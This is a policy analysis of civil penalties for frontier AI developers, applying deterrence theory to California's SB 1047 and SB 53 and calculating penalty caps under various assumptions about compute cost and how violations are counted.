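# Civil penalties for frontier AI developers: US state laws, developer revenues and EU fines

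## What is a civil penalty cap, and when does a penalty deter?

A civil penalty is money that a court orders a law-breaker to pay to the state, without a criminal conviction and separately from any compensation to victims. Legislatures use civil penalties to enforce rules on pollution, securities, privacy and consumer protection, and since 2024 legislators in several American states have included them in bills on the most capable AI models. The statutes usually set a cap, the most that a court may impose, though a judge may order far less. Many caps apply to each violation separately, so a company's total exposure depends on how a court counts violations. If a company leaves a false statement on its website for ninety days, for example, a court might count one violation or ninety, so two statutes with the same dollar cap can allow very different total penalties.

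The same conduct can bring other sanctions. Damages go to the person harmed, and courts normally base them on that person's loss. American courts sometimes add punitive damages to punish and deter, and part of the economic theory below comes from arguments about these. A criminal fine goes to the state, as a civil penalty does, but prosecutors must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, whereas in a civil case the state normally has to show only that a violation is more likely than not. An injunction is a court order to do something or stop doing it. It doesn't itself require a payment, but an order to withdraw a product can cost a company more than any penalty. Disgorgement is an order to give up profits made by breaking the law. The EU's fines on AI companies resemble civil penalties, except that the European Commission imposes them itself and the company has to go to court to contest them.

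*The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2005), a survey by two professors of law and economics, explains why the state should collect penalties when victims can sue. It argues that private suits work well when victims know who injured them, as they do after a broken contract. Private enforcement works less well when finding the violator takes effort, because bounty hunters would duplicate each other's work and the state does not want them using force. Breaches of AI safety law are often better suited to public enforcement. For example, when a developer fails to publish a safety document, no particular person has lost anything yet.

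### Whom the laws cover, and how they fix the cap

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the limit of what current systems can do. Capability is hard to define in a statute, so legislators have used the amount of computing that went into training, measured in FLOP (single arithmetic operations by a computer). The developer knows this number and can estimate it before training starts. More capable models generally need more computing, though better methods get more capability from the same amount. Legislators have added a revenue test to keep the heavier duties off start-ups and universities. Under California's SB 53 and the amended version of New York's RAISE Act, a "large frontier developer" has trained a model with more than 10^26 FLOP and has annual gross revenue, with its affiliates, above $500 million.

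SB 53 and the RAISE Act set their caps as fixed dollar amounts. Every company can look up the amount, but it doesn't rise as the company grows. A $10 million cap is 1% of annual revenue for a company that takes in $1 billion, and 0.1% once its revenue reaches $10 billion. Inflation also reduces the cap's real value unless the statute adjusts for it.

SB 1047, the California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, instead set the cap as a share of the cost of the computing used to train the model. Such a cap grows with the training run, but it stays the same even if the model sells ten times better than the developer expected. If chips become cheaper, the cap for a model of the same size falls.

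The EU AI Act sets its cap as a share of turnover, the EU term for a company's revenue in a financial year, so the cap rises and falls with revenue. A young company with a powerful model and few customers would therefore face almost no penalty unless the legislature added a fixed minimum. For a conglomerate, the cap depends heavily on whether the law counts the revenue of the whole group or only that of the unit that makes the AI.

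### The expected penalty

None of this settles whether a given cap is large enough to change what a company does. Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1974), a reprint of an article that the economist Gary Becker published in 1968, treats law-breaking as a choice like any other. People offend when they expect to do better by it than by spending their time and resources elsewhere. What sets offenders apart, in Becker's account, is their costs and benefits, not some special motivation. If *Y* is what the offence brings in, *p* the probability of conviction and *f* the fine, the offender's expected utility is

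*p* · U(*Y* − *f*) + (1 − *p*) · U(*Y*).

For a firm that cares only about average results, this simplifies to *Y* − *pf*, where *pf* is the expected penalty. Polinsky and Shavell write *g* for the gain, and in their model a party commits the harmful act if and only if *g* > *pf*. The gain includes money saved by leaving out a precaution, which is the more natural case for a safety law. The probability *p* must account for every step between the breach and the payment: somebody has to notice the breach, the attorney general has to decide to sue, and the court has to agree.

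A penalty that just outweighs the gain will stop the breach. Polinsky and Shavell ask for something else, a penalty that makes the firm bear the harm it causes. If firms paid every time, the right fine would simply equal the harm, *h*. As they pay only with probability *p*, the fine has to be larger so that the expected penalty still comes to *h*:

*f* = *h* / *p*.

Polinsky and Shavell trace the idea to Jeremy Bentham, writing in 1789. It also supplies a rationale for punitive damages. In *Punitive Damages* (1998), they argued that, for deterrence, courts should ordinarily award damages greater than the harm only if the injurer had a significant chance of escaping liability.

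An example with invented numbers illustrates the difference between the two targets. Suppose a developer can save $2 million by skipping a legally required assessment. The developer estimates a one-in-five chance of a penalty, and the cap is $5 million. Even if judges always impose the maximum, the expected penalty is $1 million, so skipping the assessment leaves the developer $1 million better off on average. To reverse that, the legislature would have to raise the penalty above $10 million, or the regulator would have to raise the probability above 40%. Now suppose that skipping the assessment also adds $6 million to the expected harm to other people. Dividing that harm by the probability of a penalty gives a fine of $30 million, which is more than enough to deter this developer.

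A second developer, whose assessment costs $8 million, would still skip it and face an expected penalty of $6 million. In the model this is the right outcome, because the assessment costs more than the harm it prevents. Many legislators would disagree, since they meant to require the assessment even when a penalty would be cheaper. To deter the second firm, they would need a penalty of more than $40 million. Becker notes that the model's aim and the legislators' aim both call for penalties high enough to end an offence altogether if it always does more harm than it brings in gain and if catching and punishing offenders costs nothing.

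In the simplest version of deterrence theory, the only limit on a fine should be the offender's whole wealth. Catching people costs money and raising a fine costs almost nothing, so the state could save by catching few offenders and fining them ruinously. Polinsky and Shavell derive this result and then list reasons for doubting it. Bearing the risk of a ruinous fine is itself a harm to risk-averse parties, and if every offence carries the maximum, someone who has committed a small offence has no reason to stop short of a large one. Courts also make mistakes. If they didn't, a very high penalty for breaking a clear rule would do no damage, because a firm that kept to the rule would never pay it. When duties are vague and courts are fallible, careful firms run the risk too. These are respectable arguments for moderation, but once a cap rules out the large fine, only a high probability of enforcement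 can make up for the lost deterrence.

### When the firm cannot pay

The formula *h*/*p* applies only if the firm owns at least that much. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, considers what happens when it does not. Someone with $30,000 who causes $100,000 of harm will lose only $30,000, so he treats the accident as if it had done $30,000 of harm. In Shavell's corporate example, an electric utility with assets of $100 million may build a nuclear plant that it should not build, because the plant could cause losses in the billions and most of them would fall on others. The utility may also spend too little on the plant's safety.

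The invented developer would be in the same position if it owned only $8 million. A one-in-five chance of losing everything would cost it $1.6 million on average, less than the $2 million it saves, so no fine would deter it. Larger companies can reach this point too, because the formula divides the harm by *p*. With a one-in-ten chance of a penalty, the required fine exceeds a company's assets once the harm exceeds a tenth of them. If a disaster cost more than the developer was worth, the developer could not pay the required fine even if punishment were certain.

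Laws about safety procedures can partly avoid this problem, because the state can seek a penalty for a breach before anything has gone wrong. Polinsky and Shavell note that where harm is uncertain, *h* can stand for expected harm. If a breach adds a one-in-ten-thousand chance of a trillion-dollar catastrophe, the expected harm is $100 million. With a one-in-ten chance of a penalty, the formula gives $1 billion, which a very rich company could pay, though it could not pay $1 trillion. A penalty for the breach can therefore, in principle, deter where a penalty after the catastrophe cannot, provided that someone can produce a defensible estimate of the risk.

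Shavell also considers direct safety regulation as a remedy, on similar grounds, but the regulator has to know which precautions to require, and a firm that complies still pays nothing for the remaining risk. Compulsory liability insurance would make the firm pay for expected losses through its premiums, which helps if insurers can see how careful the firm is. If they can't, a fully insured firm may take less care than one with its own assets at stake. The state could also require a minimum level of assets, though Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, warns that such rules can exclude parties who have few assets but should be allowed to take part. The $500 million revenue threshold in the state AI laws determines which duties apply. It is not a minimum asset requirement, since a developer below it may still train a frontier model. Criminal liability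 is another remedy, because the threat of prison can deter people who would not be deterred by the loss of a company's money.

### Revenue, gain or harm

A legislature can base a cap on the firm's revenue, its gain from the breach, or the harm that the breach risks. Revenue is the easiest of these to find but, on the theory just set out, the hardest to justify, because a company weighs what it would gain against what it would pay, and its size does not enter that comparison. Polinsky and Shavell made this argument to the US Supreme Court in a 2006 brief with the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, in support of the tobacco company Philip Morris. They wrote that a firm that can avoid $200 in damages by buying a $100 safety device will do so whether its profits are in the thousands or the billions. The brief is advocacy, but its argument does not depend on who the client was. The law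 review article *Punitive Damages and the Rule of Law* also finds the defendant's wealth irrelevant to deterrence.

The brief also warns against counting a company's size twice. Suppose the penalty for each punishable act is 1% of a company's net worth, and companies commit one such act for every $100 million they are worth. A $100 million company pays $1 million, or 1% of its net worth. A $1 billion company pays $10 million for each of ten acts, or 10%. A turnover-based cap that applied per violation could have the same effect.

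Bentham, by contrast, wanted fines to take a set share of the offender's fortune. Becker quotes him but disagrees, arguing that a fine should depend on the harm. *Reflections on Optimal Punishment* (Friedman 1981) showed that setting punishment equal to damage is a special case of a more general rule, under which the right punishment may be higher or lower than the damage. There is also a simpler reason to tie AI developers' fines to revenue. If a developer skips a safety step and gets a model to customers a month earlier, it gains roughly a month of extra sales, an amount that grows with the company. Revenue is a proxy for the gain in that case, but a poor one when the breach saves only the cost of writing a report.

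Some American statutes measure the offender's gain directly and base the penalty on it. *Should Liability Be Based on the Harm to the Victim* (Polinsky and Shavell, 1993) found that this can fail to deter if the court underestimates the gain even slightly. If an act brings in $1,000 and the court puts the gain at $950, the offender keeps $50 and goes ahead, whether the harm is $2,000 or $200,000. In the paper's numerical example, errors of at most $1 in measuring gains and harms of $1 to $100 cut social welfare by 32% when liability was based on gain and by less than 1% when it was based on harm. A firm that only has to hand back its gain when caught also keeps the gain whenever it is not caught.

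They therefore preferred to base penalties on harm. But when firms can foresee the court's errors, harm is guaranteed to be the better basis only if errors about harm are small enough. Estimates of the harm from an AI catastrophe could be wrong by orders of magnitude, and the harm from a late or missing safety report is even harder to estimate.

For the invented developer with $2 million to save, a penalty based on the gain would have to be just above $10 million, and one based on the harm would be $30 million. If the developer took in $500 million a year, a cap of 1% of revenue would be $5 million, too little to deter it. If it took in $20 billion, the cap would be $200 million, although the saving and the harm would be the same.

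## How large would SB 1047's penalties have been?

State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The bill would have put safety duties on developers of "covered models", initially defined as models trained using more than 10^26 FLOP of computing that cost more than $100 million. A developer would have had to write a safety protocol and publish a redacted copy, hire an independent auditor every year, and report safety incidents to the attorney general within 72 hours. It could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", which broadly meant mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September, so no court interpreted its penalty clause.

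### What the attorney general could have sought

Section 22606 of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), in the enrolled version, the final text that both houses passed, would have let the attorney general seek civil penalties based on the cost of the computing power used to train the model. The maximum would have been 10% of that cost for a first violation and 30% for any later one. The court would have calculated the cost using the average market price of cloud computing at the time of training, regardless of what the developer had paid, so a company that owned its chips would have faced the same cap as one that rented them.

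The percentages applied only to violations on or after 1 January 2026 that caused death or bodily harm to another person, harm to property, or theft or misappropriation of property, or that constituted an imminent risk or threat to public safety. This condition was far easier to meet than the definition of critical harm, since a violation that injured one person was enough. But a developer that failed to publish its protocol or skipped an audit would ordinarily have owed nothing. To win a penalty, the attorney general would have had to show that the omission caused such harm, or persuade a court that it put the public in imminent danger.

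The section set no overall limit on a developer's penalties. If a court found three qualifying violations and counted them separately, the maximum would have been 10% plus 30% plus 30%, or 70% of the compute cost. A fourth would have raised it to 100%. The bill did not define "first violation", so a court might have applied the 30% rate to the second violation in a single lawsuit, or only to a developer that broke the law again after losing a case.

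Auditors and operators of large computing clusters faced much lower caps, and their penalties did not depend on whether a violation caused harm. The maximum was $50,000 for a first violation, $100,000 for any later one and $10 million in aggregate for related violations. A cluster operator had to identify customers who bought enough computing to train a covered model, keep records for seven years and be able to shut down a customer's work. These duties applied only to clusters with a theoretical capacity of at least 10^20 operations per second, or roughly 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. A cluster of that size, with every chip rented out at $2 an hour, would take in the $50,000 maximum for a first violation in fifteen minutes.

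This part was loosely drafted. The clause on auditors cites paragraph (6) of the audit rules, which requires the developer to publish the audit report, but the ban on misrepresentation by auditors is in paragraph (7). The bill gives the $50,000 figure only in reference to the section on computing clusters, so the cap on an auditor's first violation is uncertain.

Besides penalties, the attorney general could have asked for an injunction, damages, punitive damages, legal costs and any other relief the court thought appropriate. The harm condition did not apply to these remedies, and the bill did not cap either kind of damages. For retaliation against whistleblowers, the state could have sought the penalty already in California's Labor Code.

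A developer might have tried to limit its exposure by putting a risky model in a subsidiary with few assets, deliberately recreating Shavell's judgment-proof problem. Section 22606 therefore applied when a court found that affiliated companies had purposely and unreasonably arranged their structure to limit or avoid liability, and that the structure would frustrate recovery. The court then had to disregard corporate formalities and hold the affiliates jointly and severally liable, so that the state could collect the whole sum from any of them. A parent that had set up such a subsidiary for ordinary business reasons would have kept its protection under this rule. The section also voided contract terms that shifted a developer's liability to its customers.

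### How the clause changed between March and August

The California Legislature amended the bill ten times between 20 March and 22 August 2024. The penalty percentages stayed the same from the March draft onwards, but legislators changed the amount they were calculated from and when they applied.

The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), an analysis of the March draft, gives the caps as 10% and 30% of the cost of developing the model, excluding labour. That cost could have included data, electricity and failed experiments, and only the developer's own accounts would have shown the total. In June, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) still described the caps as percentages of development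 cost. But the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), the draft of 3 July, uses compute cost as the base in both its new penalty clause and the one it replaced. Either the amendments of 20 June changed the base, or the Assembly committee's summary was out of date.

Neither committee explained the change. A likely reason is that developers already had to estimate the market price of their training compute to find out whether the bill applied to them. If the penalty used the same number, the court would not have had to decide which of a company's expenses counted as development.

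The change to the harm condition mattered more. Under the March draft, the state could obtain an injunction, damages or an order to shut down or delete a model only if there was actual harm or an imminent threat, but it could obtain a civil penalty without either. Wiener then agreed with the Assembly privacy committee to restructure enforcement in collaboration with the Assembly Judiciary Committee. The July draft removed the condition for damages, kept it for injunctions and still did not apply it to civil penalties.

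Under the July draft, a developer that failed to write an adequate protocol could have owed 10% of its compute cost even before any harm or threat of harm, but a court could have ordered it to stop using the model only after the model had caused or threatened harm. The enrolled bill, which went to the governor, would have let a court intervene at once but impose a penalty only after harm or an imminent threat arose.

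This happened in August, when the bill's backers were making concessions. The Los Angeles Times (2024) reported on 16 August that the bill had passed a key committee with amendments to make it more palatable to Silicon Valley. TechRepublic's headline, *Controversial California AI Law Moves Forward with Amendments from Anthropic*, credits the amendments to the developer of Claude. The penalty changes fit the Los Angeles Times's description, but on injunctions, developers lost a protection that had been in the bill since March.

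Other changes between July and the final text softened the consequences of a breach. A signed statement replaced the compliance certificate that a company officer would have had to make under penalty of perjury. Cluster operators gained the most, because the July draft had a single penalty clause for everyone. As written, an operator that kept poor records could have owed 10% of the cost of training its customer's model.

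### From operations to dollars

At the $100 million threshold the arithmetic is simple: the caps are $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a later one, the same figures that New York's legislature would write into the RAISE Act as fixed sums. For a larger model, someone has to convert operations into chip-hours and chip-hours into money. If *C* is the number of operations in the training run, *s* the chip's peak speed in operations per second, *u* the share of that speed which the run achieves and *P* the price of a chip for an hour, then

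compute cost = *C* × *P* / (3,600 × *s* × *u*),

and the caps are 10% and 30% of the result.

A training run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP on H100s would cost about $694 million in compute, so the cap would be $69 million for a first violation and $208 million for a later one. This estimate assumes a price of $2 per chip-hour and chips running at 40% of their peak speed, since chips in a large run are often idle until data or results from other chips arrive. An H100's peak is about 10^15 operations per second at 16-bit precision, a common number format for training. At 40% of that, each chip performs 4 × 10^14 operations per second, or 1.44 × 10^18 per hour, and the run takes about 347 million chip-hours.

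These inputs are assumptions, and the answer is sensitive to them:

| Training run (FLOP) | Share of peak speed | Price per chip-hour | Compute cost | Cap, first violation | Cap, later violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 | 40% | $2 | $139 million | $14 million | $42 million |
| 5 × 10^26 | 40% | $1 | $347 million | $35 million | $104 million |
| 5 × 10^26 | 40% | $2 | $694 million | $69 million | $208 million |
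| 5 × 10^26 | 40% | $3 | $1,042 million | $104 million | $313 million |
| 5 × 10^26 | 30% | $2 | $926 million | $93 million | $278 million |
| 5 × 10^26 | 50% | $2 | $556 million | $56 million | $167 million |
| 10^27 | 40% | $2 | $1,389 million | $139 million | $417 million |

The cost of the smallest run in the table roughly matches an estimate from the bill's supporters. Encode Justice, a youth organisation that co-sponsored the bill, told the California Senate Judiciary Committee that a model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP would cost at least $100 million to develop.

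For a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP, tripling the hourly price triples the cap, from $35 million to $104 million. In a real case the two sides would have argued over that price. Cloud companies charge less for long contracts than for hourly rental, and the bill had no rule on how to average the two or on the type of chip. The cap would also have depended on the number format, because an H100 works about twice as fast at 8-bit precision as at 16-bit, and the bill counted every operation alike. An 8-bit run at $2 an hour would have had about the same cap as a 16-bit run at $1.

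If a court had calculated the penalty cap from the chip-hours a developer actually used, a company that used its chips inefficiently in training would have faced a higher cap than a more efficient rival with an identical model. The court could have avoided this by assuming a standard efficiency, but it would have had to choose the figure itself.

The cap could have been lower than $10 million for some fine-tuned models. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on new data, and someone who fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 FLOP, at a cost above $10 million, would have created a new covered model. If a court had counted only the fine-tuning compute, the caps could have been little more than $1 million and $3 million. If it had also counted the original training, the fine-tuner could have faced a cap based partly on another company's spending.

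### Compute cost as a base for penalties

Basing the penalty cap on compute cost does have advantages. A developer knows roughly, before training starts, the maximum penalty for one violation. Unlike a cap based on turnover, it also works for a laboratory that gives its model away or keeps it for internal research, and nobody has to decide which parts of a conglomerate's revenue count.

Tying the penalty cap to training cost also has some connection with risk. Wiener explained in the Senate analysis that a model's average performance rises predictably with its training compute, though its performance on any particular task is harder to predict. Industry groups led by the California Chamber of Commerce replied, in the same document, that smaller models can be more dangerous than larger ones. They were objecting to the definition of a covered model, but the objection also applies to the penalty,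 because doubling the training cost doubles the cap even if the model couldn't do twice the damage.

The connection also weakens with time. If the price of computing halved, a developer could train the same model for $347 million instead of $694 million, and its first-violation cap would fall from $69 million to $35 million although the model was no safer. Better training methods would have a similar effect. Caps for the newest models could still rise if training runs grew enough to outweigh both effects. Caps for models with older capabilities would fall as more companies became able to build such models.

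Eventually the cap would drop to zero. On the assumptions above, a run just over 10^26 FLOP would cost less than $100 million once the price of an H100 fell below $1.44 an hour. The model would then no longer be covered, and the developer would have no duties to breach. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection anticipated this, noting in its analysis that the state could revise the compute threshold by regulation from 2027, but that only the legislature could change the $100 million threshold. The bill also raised that threshold every year with inflation, so the gap between it and the cost of such a run would have widened as computing got cheaper.

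The cap does not depend on the model's revenue. Two developers that each spent $694 million on training compute would face the same $69 million cap, even if one had revenue of $500 million a year and the other $20 billion. If skipping a safety step let each release a month early, the smaller company would gain about $42 million in sales and the larger about $1.7 billion. Revenue is therefore a better proxy than compute cost for the gain from breaches that speed up a release.

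The cap looks small compared with the harm. For a model at the threshold, the penalty would be $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a later one, or 2% and 6% of the $500 million of damage that could count as critical harm. The formula in the previous section, harm divided by the probability of a penalty, would give a penalty of at least $500 million. Damages would have had to make up most of the difference, which would be possible only if the developer could afford to pay them.

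The harm condition probably weakened deterrence more than the choice of base did. The invented developer discussed earlier could save $2 million by skipping an assessment and put the chance of a penalty at one in five. If it had trained the $694 million model, its expected penalty under the July draft would have been up to $13.9 million, enough to deter it. Under the enrolled bill, the state would also have needed to show harm or an imminent threat. If one such breach in a hundred led to either, and the state then won the maximum penalty half the time, the expected penalty would fall to about $350,000, and the developer would do better to skip the assessment.

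These probabilities are invented, but the cause of the drop applies generally. The August amendments removed most of the advantage of penalising an unsafe procedure before it leads to a disaster. The words "imminent risk" preserved some of it, and the attorney general could still have asked a court to order the missing assessment. Such an order would stop the breach once the state knew of it, but it would do little to deter a developer that expects not to be caught, because at worst the developer would have to do the assessment late and pay the legal costs.

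The bill did more to raise the chance that violations would be discovered. It protected employees who went to the attorney general, and it gave the attorney general access to unredacted protocols and audit reports. The final text also moved the start of compulsory independent audits from 2028 to 2026. A higher chance of discovery could have made up for a lower cap on penalties, but only for violations that carried a penalty.

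### The argument over the penalties

In April, the California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber, 2024) called the penalties excessively harsh, listing possible criminal liability and the deletion of models alongside the 10% and 30% fines. Much of its complaint was about uncertainty. The bill required developers to certify, under penalty of perjury, that a model lacked hazardous capabilities, and CalChamber thought the certainty required was impracticable, if not impossible, to obtain. This objection is stronger than the one about the size of the fines, because vague duties put careful companies at risk too.

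By August legislators had addressed much of the objection. They had removed the perjury clause and now required developers to take "reasonable care", a familiar standard in American negligence law. Section 22606 listed what a court should consider, including the quality of the developer's protocol, how faithfully the developer followed it and how it compared with those of developers of similarly powerful models. None of these factors was conclusive, so a developer still could not be sure in advance that it had done enough, but the harm condition protected it from penalties over paperwork disputes.

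Supporters mostly defended strong enforcement in general rather than arguing for 10% over 5% or 20%. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind current AI systems, told the Senate committee that California needed legislation "with real teeth". According to a CalMatters transcript, Wiener stressed in committee that the bill covered only models that cost at least $100 million to train. This limit addresses the fear that a fine would ruin a start-up.

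Supporters also argued that the bill would be easy to comply with, which affects how large a penalty it needed. Two former OpenAI employees wrote to Newsom that its requirements were extremely light and that OpenAI claimed to meet most of them voluntarily, according to TechRepublic. OpenAI said they had mischaracterised its position. The Assembly privacy committee also thought the required risk assessments broadly matched what developers already claimed to do. If so, a developer would have saved little by breaking the law, and even a small expected penalty might have been enough to deter it. But eight of California's 52 members of Congress warned that the bill posed unnecessary risks to the state's economy for very little safety benefit. If compliance was as expensive as opponents feared, developers would have had more to gain by skipping it, and the penalty would have had to be larger to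 deter them.

The Assembly passed the final text on 28 August 2024 and the Senate on 29 August. Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. He then convened a working group to draw up a framework for regulating frontier models, according to *Artificial intelligence models* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of Wiener's next bill, SB 53.

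## What does SB 53's cap of $1 million per violation cover?

In June 2025, the governor's working group recommended more transparency from frontier developers, a system for reporting serious incidents and protection for whistleblowers. Wiener amended SB 53 to follow this advice, and Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025. Unlike SB 1047, SB 53 does not forbid developers from releasing dangerous models or make them liable for harm their models cause. Wiener ended one message about the amendments with "No liability", according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*.

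The central duty is to write, publish and comply with a "frontier AI framework", a document that describes how the developer assesses and limits catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is, broadly, a risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident.

### The four failures

Section 22757.15, which Counsel Stack's *California § 22757.15* (2025) reproduces as it has stood since 1 January 2026, imposes a civil penalty on a large frontier developer that:

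- fails to publish or transmit a compliant document that the act requires;
- makes a false or misleading statement that the act prohibits;
- fails to report a safety incident as the act requires; or
- fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework.

The amount depends on the severity of the violation and cannot exceed $1 million per violation. Only the attorney general can sue for it.

The rest of the act, available in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in an online archive of AI laws, specifies the required documents. They are the framework, a transparency report for each new or substantially modified frontier model, and regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from models that the developer uses internally. The summaries go to the state's Office of Emergency Services and stay confidential. Because a document has to be "compliant", a developer can also owe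 a penalty for publishing a framework that omits a required topic.

SB 53 bans developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, how they manage it, or whether they follow their frameworks. It exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. But few events count as critical safety incidents. The theft of a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. The July draft required developers to report any theft of weights. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025), a San Francisco Public Press article, quotes Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, one of the bill's sponsors, as saying that theft matters before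 anyone is hurt because whoever fully controls a model can train its safeguards away.

Breaking the framework is the only one of the four failures that concerns how a developer handles its models rather than what it tells people. Unlike SB 1047's penalties, the penalty for this failure requires neither harm nor an imminent threat. The attorney general doesn't have to prove that the developer knew about the breach.

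The cap applies to each violation, such as a developer failing to follow its framework, publish its documents, tell the truth or report an incident on time. A developer whose model caused 50 deaths would owe nothing under section 22757.15 if it had met all of these duties. If it had failed in several, it could owe more than $1 million, and it could owe the same if nobody had died. This differs from Winshell's description of the cap as $1 million for causing a mass-casualty event, or $20,000 per life if 50 people die.

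The clause also leaves some of the act's duties without a penalty. A frontier developer with revenue of $400 million must publish a basic transparency report, report incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but it would owe no civil penalty for breaking these rules because section 22757.15 applies only to large frontier developers. The revenue test uses the preceding calendar year, so a company whose annual revenue first exceeds $500 million in 2027 will be exempt from the penalty until January 2028, however powerful its models are. Even a large developer owes no penalty merely for breaking the act's requirement to keep unredacted copies of its documents for five years.

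Unlike SB 1047, section 22757.15 provides only for a penalty, not for injunctions or damages. If a developer releases a model without a transparency report, the attorney general can use the section to seek up to $1 million, but not to seek a court order requiring the developer to publish the report or withdraw the model. The act's whistleblower chapter does allow an employee to seek an injunction against retaliation. The act also preserves remedies under existing law, so the attorney general could try to get an injunction through the Unfair Competition Law, California's general statute against unlawful business practices.

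### From $10 million to $1 million

Wiener's draft of 8 July 2025 left the dollar amounts blank, with a separate blank for wilful or reckless violations. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a hearing on 16 July, called the penalty provisions vague and set out amendments that Wiener had accepted. These graded the penalty by whether the developer knew of the violation and whether it created a material risk of death, serious injury or catastrophe. In September, legislators replaced the grades with a single cap.

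| Violation | Cap in July | Cap in the act |
|---|---|---|
| Unknowing, no material risk | $10,000 | $1 million |
| Knowing without material risk, or unknowing with it | $100,000 | $1 million |
| Knowing, with material risk, first time | $1 million | $1 million |
| Knowing, with material risk, repeated | $10 million | $1 million |

The cap fell tenfold from the July version of the bill, as news reports said, but only for repeated, knowing and dangerous violations. For accidental and harmless violations, it rose a hundredfold. The July version also gave a developer 30 days after notice from the attorney general to correct its first accidental and harmless violation, so a developer that published a late document within that time owed nothing. The act has no such grace period.

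A court would presumably find a harmless late report not very severe and order far less than $1 million. But the attorney general can now seek up to $1 million without proving that the developer knew of a violation or that it created a material risk, although evidence of both would help to show severity. Under the July version, the state would have had to prove both to win more than $100,000 for a violation. However, the change also removed the only penalty that rose when a developer broke the law again.

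The published record does not show who asked for the lower maximum. In its September analysis, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists it among several changes that narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns". Another change raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, so fewer companies could owe a penalty. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed the bill, while CalChamber, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association opposed it unless legislators amended it.

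Wiener's spokesman, Erik Mebust, told the San Francisco Public Press that the late changes came out of discussions with the governor's office, technology companies, advocacy groups, safety experts and academics. He said Anthropic had given technical assistance and Wiener had held talks with TechNet. Wiener said he could not recall many of the details. In a later article, the San Francisco Public Press reported that it had requested legislative records and received letters to other committees, but no direct communications with Wiener's office. Sunny Gandhi of Encode, another sponsor, said in that article that AI companies had pressed Wiener's team about the whistleblower clause. These accounts are good evidence that the industry influenced the bill, but they don't show who wanted the lower penalty.

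### What counts as one violation?

The act does not define "violation". It has no rule that each day of a violation counts separately, no limit on the total for related violations and no list of factors for judging severity. The penalty clause refers to "a compliant document", "a statement" and "an incident", which suggests one violation for each document, statement or incident. There is no equally obvious way to count breaches of a framework, because a framework may contain dozens of commitments covering several models.

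Suppose a developer launches two models on the same day, a general one and a version with further training for programming. Both are frontier models, because the act counts the original training compute as well as the fine-tuning. The developer publishes no transparency report. It also skips a test promised in its framework, of whether each model could help someone make a biological weapon, and then announces on its website that it completed every promised test. The attorney general sues after 60 days, and the developer has corrected nothing. If the court ordered the maximum for every violation, the total would depend on how it counted:

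| Method of counting | Violations | Maximum total |
|---|---|---|
| The whole launch as one violation | 1 | $1 million |
| One missing document, one statement, one skipped safeguard | 3 | $3 million |
| Each of these failures for each model | 6 | $6 million |
| Each of these failures for each day | 180 | $180 million |
| Each of these failures for each model and each day | 360 | $360 million |

The clause lists the failures separately, so it is hard to read it as treating the whole launch as one violation. A court might also count different failures in different ways. The duty to publish a transparency report arises with each new model, so it seems fair to count two missing reports, even if the developer would have put both in one document. The website has only one false statement. The skipped test could be one breach of the framework or two. The maximum penalty would then be $4 million or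 $5 million.

The attorney general could argue for counting each day as a separate violation because the report is still missing on the sixtieth day and the false statement is still online. The act also tells courts to read it liberally to achieve its purposes. But legislatures that want daily penalties usually write them into the statute. The developer could also argue that the breach was complete on the day of the launch, because the report was due by then. The July grace period, which legislators later deleted, treated a missing or late document as one violation that the developer could cure by publishing. This suggests that the drafters did not intend to count violations by the day, though a court may give little weight to a deleted provision. Daily counting makes more sense for a safeguard that should run continuously, such as monitoring users for attempts to build weapons, than for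 a test that the developer should have run once before release.

The skipped test and the false statement arise from the same omission, but the act lists them as separate failures, so the state could seek a penalty for each. If the managers reasonably believed their staff had run the test, the good-faith exception would cover the statement, but the developer could still owe a penalty for skipping the test.

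How a court counts violations matters more than the $1 million figure. The developer in the earlier examples would skip its $2 million assessment unless the penalty exceeded $10 million. If it had promised that assessment in its framework, it would be deterred only by the prospect of at least eleven violations, each penalized at the maximum. It could reach eleven in as many days if the court treated each day as a separate violation, but probably never would if the court counted one violation per document.

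### Does the penalty encourage vaguer frameworks?

Under SB 53, a developer can owe a civil penalty for breaking commitments in its own framework. If it promises that outside experts will test every model for two weeks before release but gives them only one week, the attorney general has a simple case. If it promises "appropriate external testing", the attorney general may have no case. The developer that makes the most precise commitments therefore takes on the greatest legal risk, even if its models are the safest. A cautious lawyer would advise a developer to promise less, and the public would then learn less about its plans.

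During the summer, legislators made it easier for developers to draft evasively. The digests in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025) show that earlier versions of the bill required a safety protocol that "describes in specific detail" matters such as testing procedures, whereas the act requires a framework that "describes how the large frontier developer approaches" its topics. The July amendments would also have required annual independent audits from 2030, in which the auditor had to identify any part of the protocol too unclear to show whether the developer had complied. Legislators removed the audits before the bill passed.

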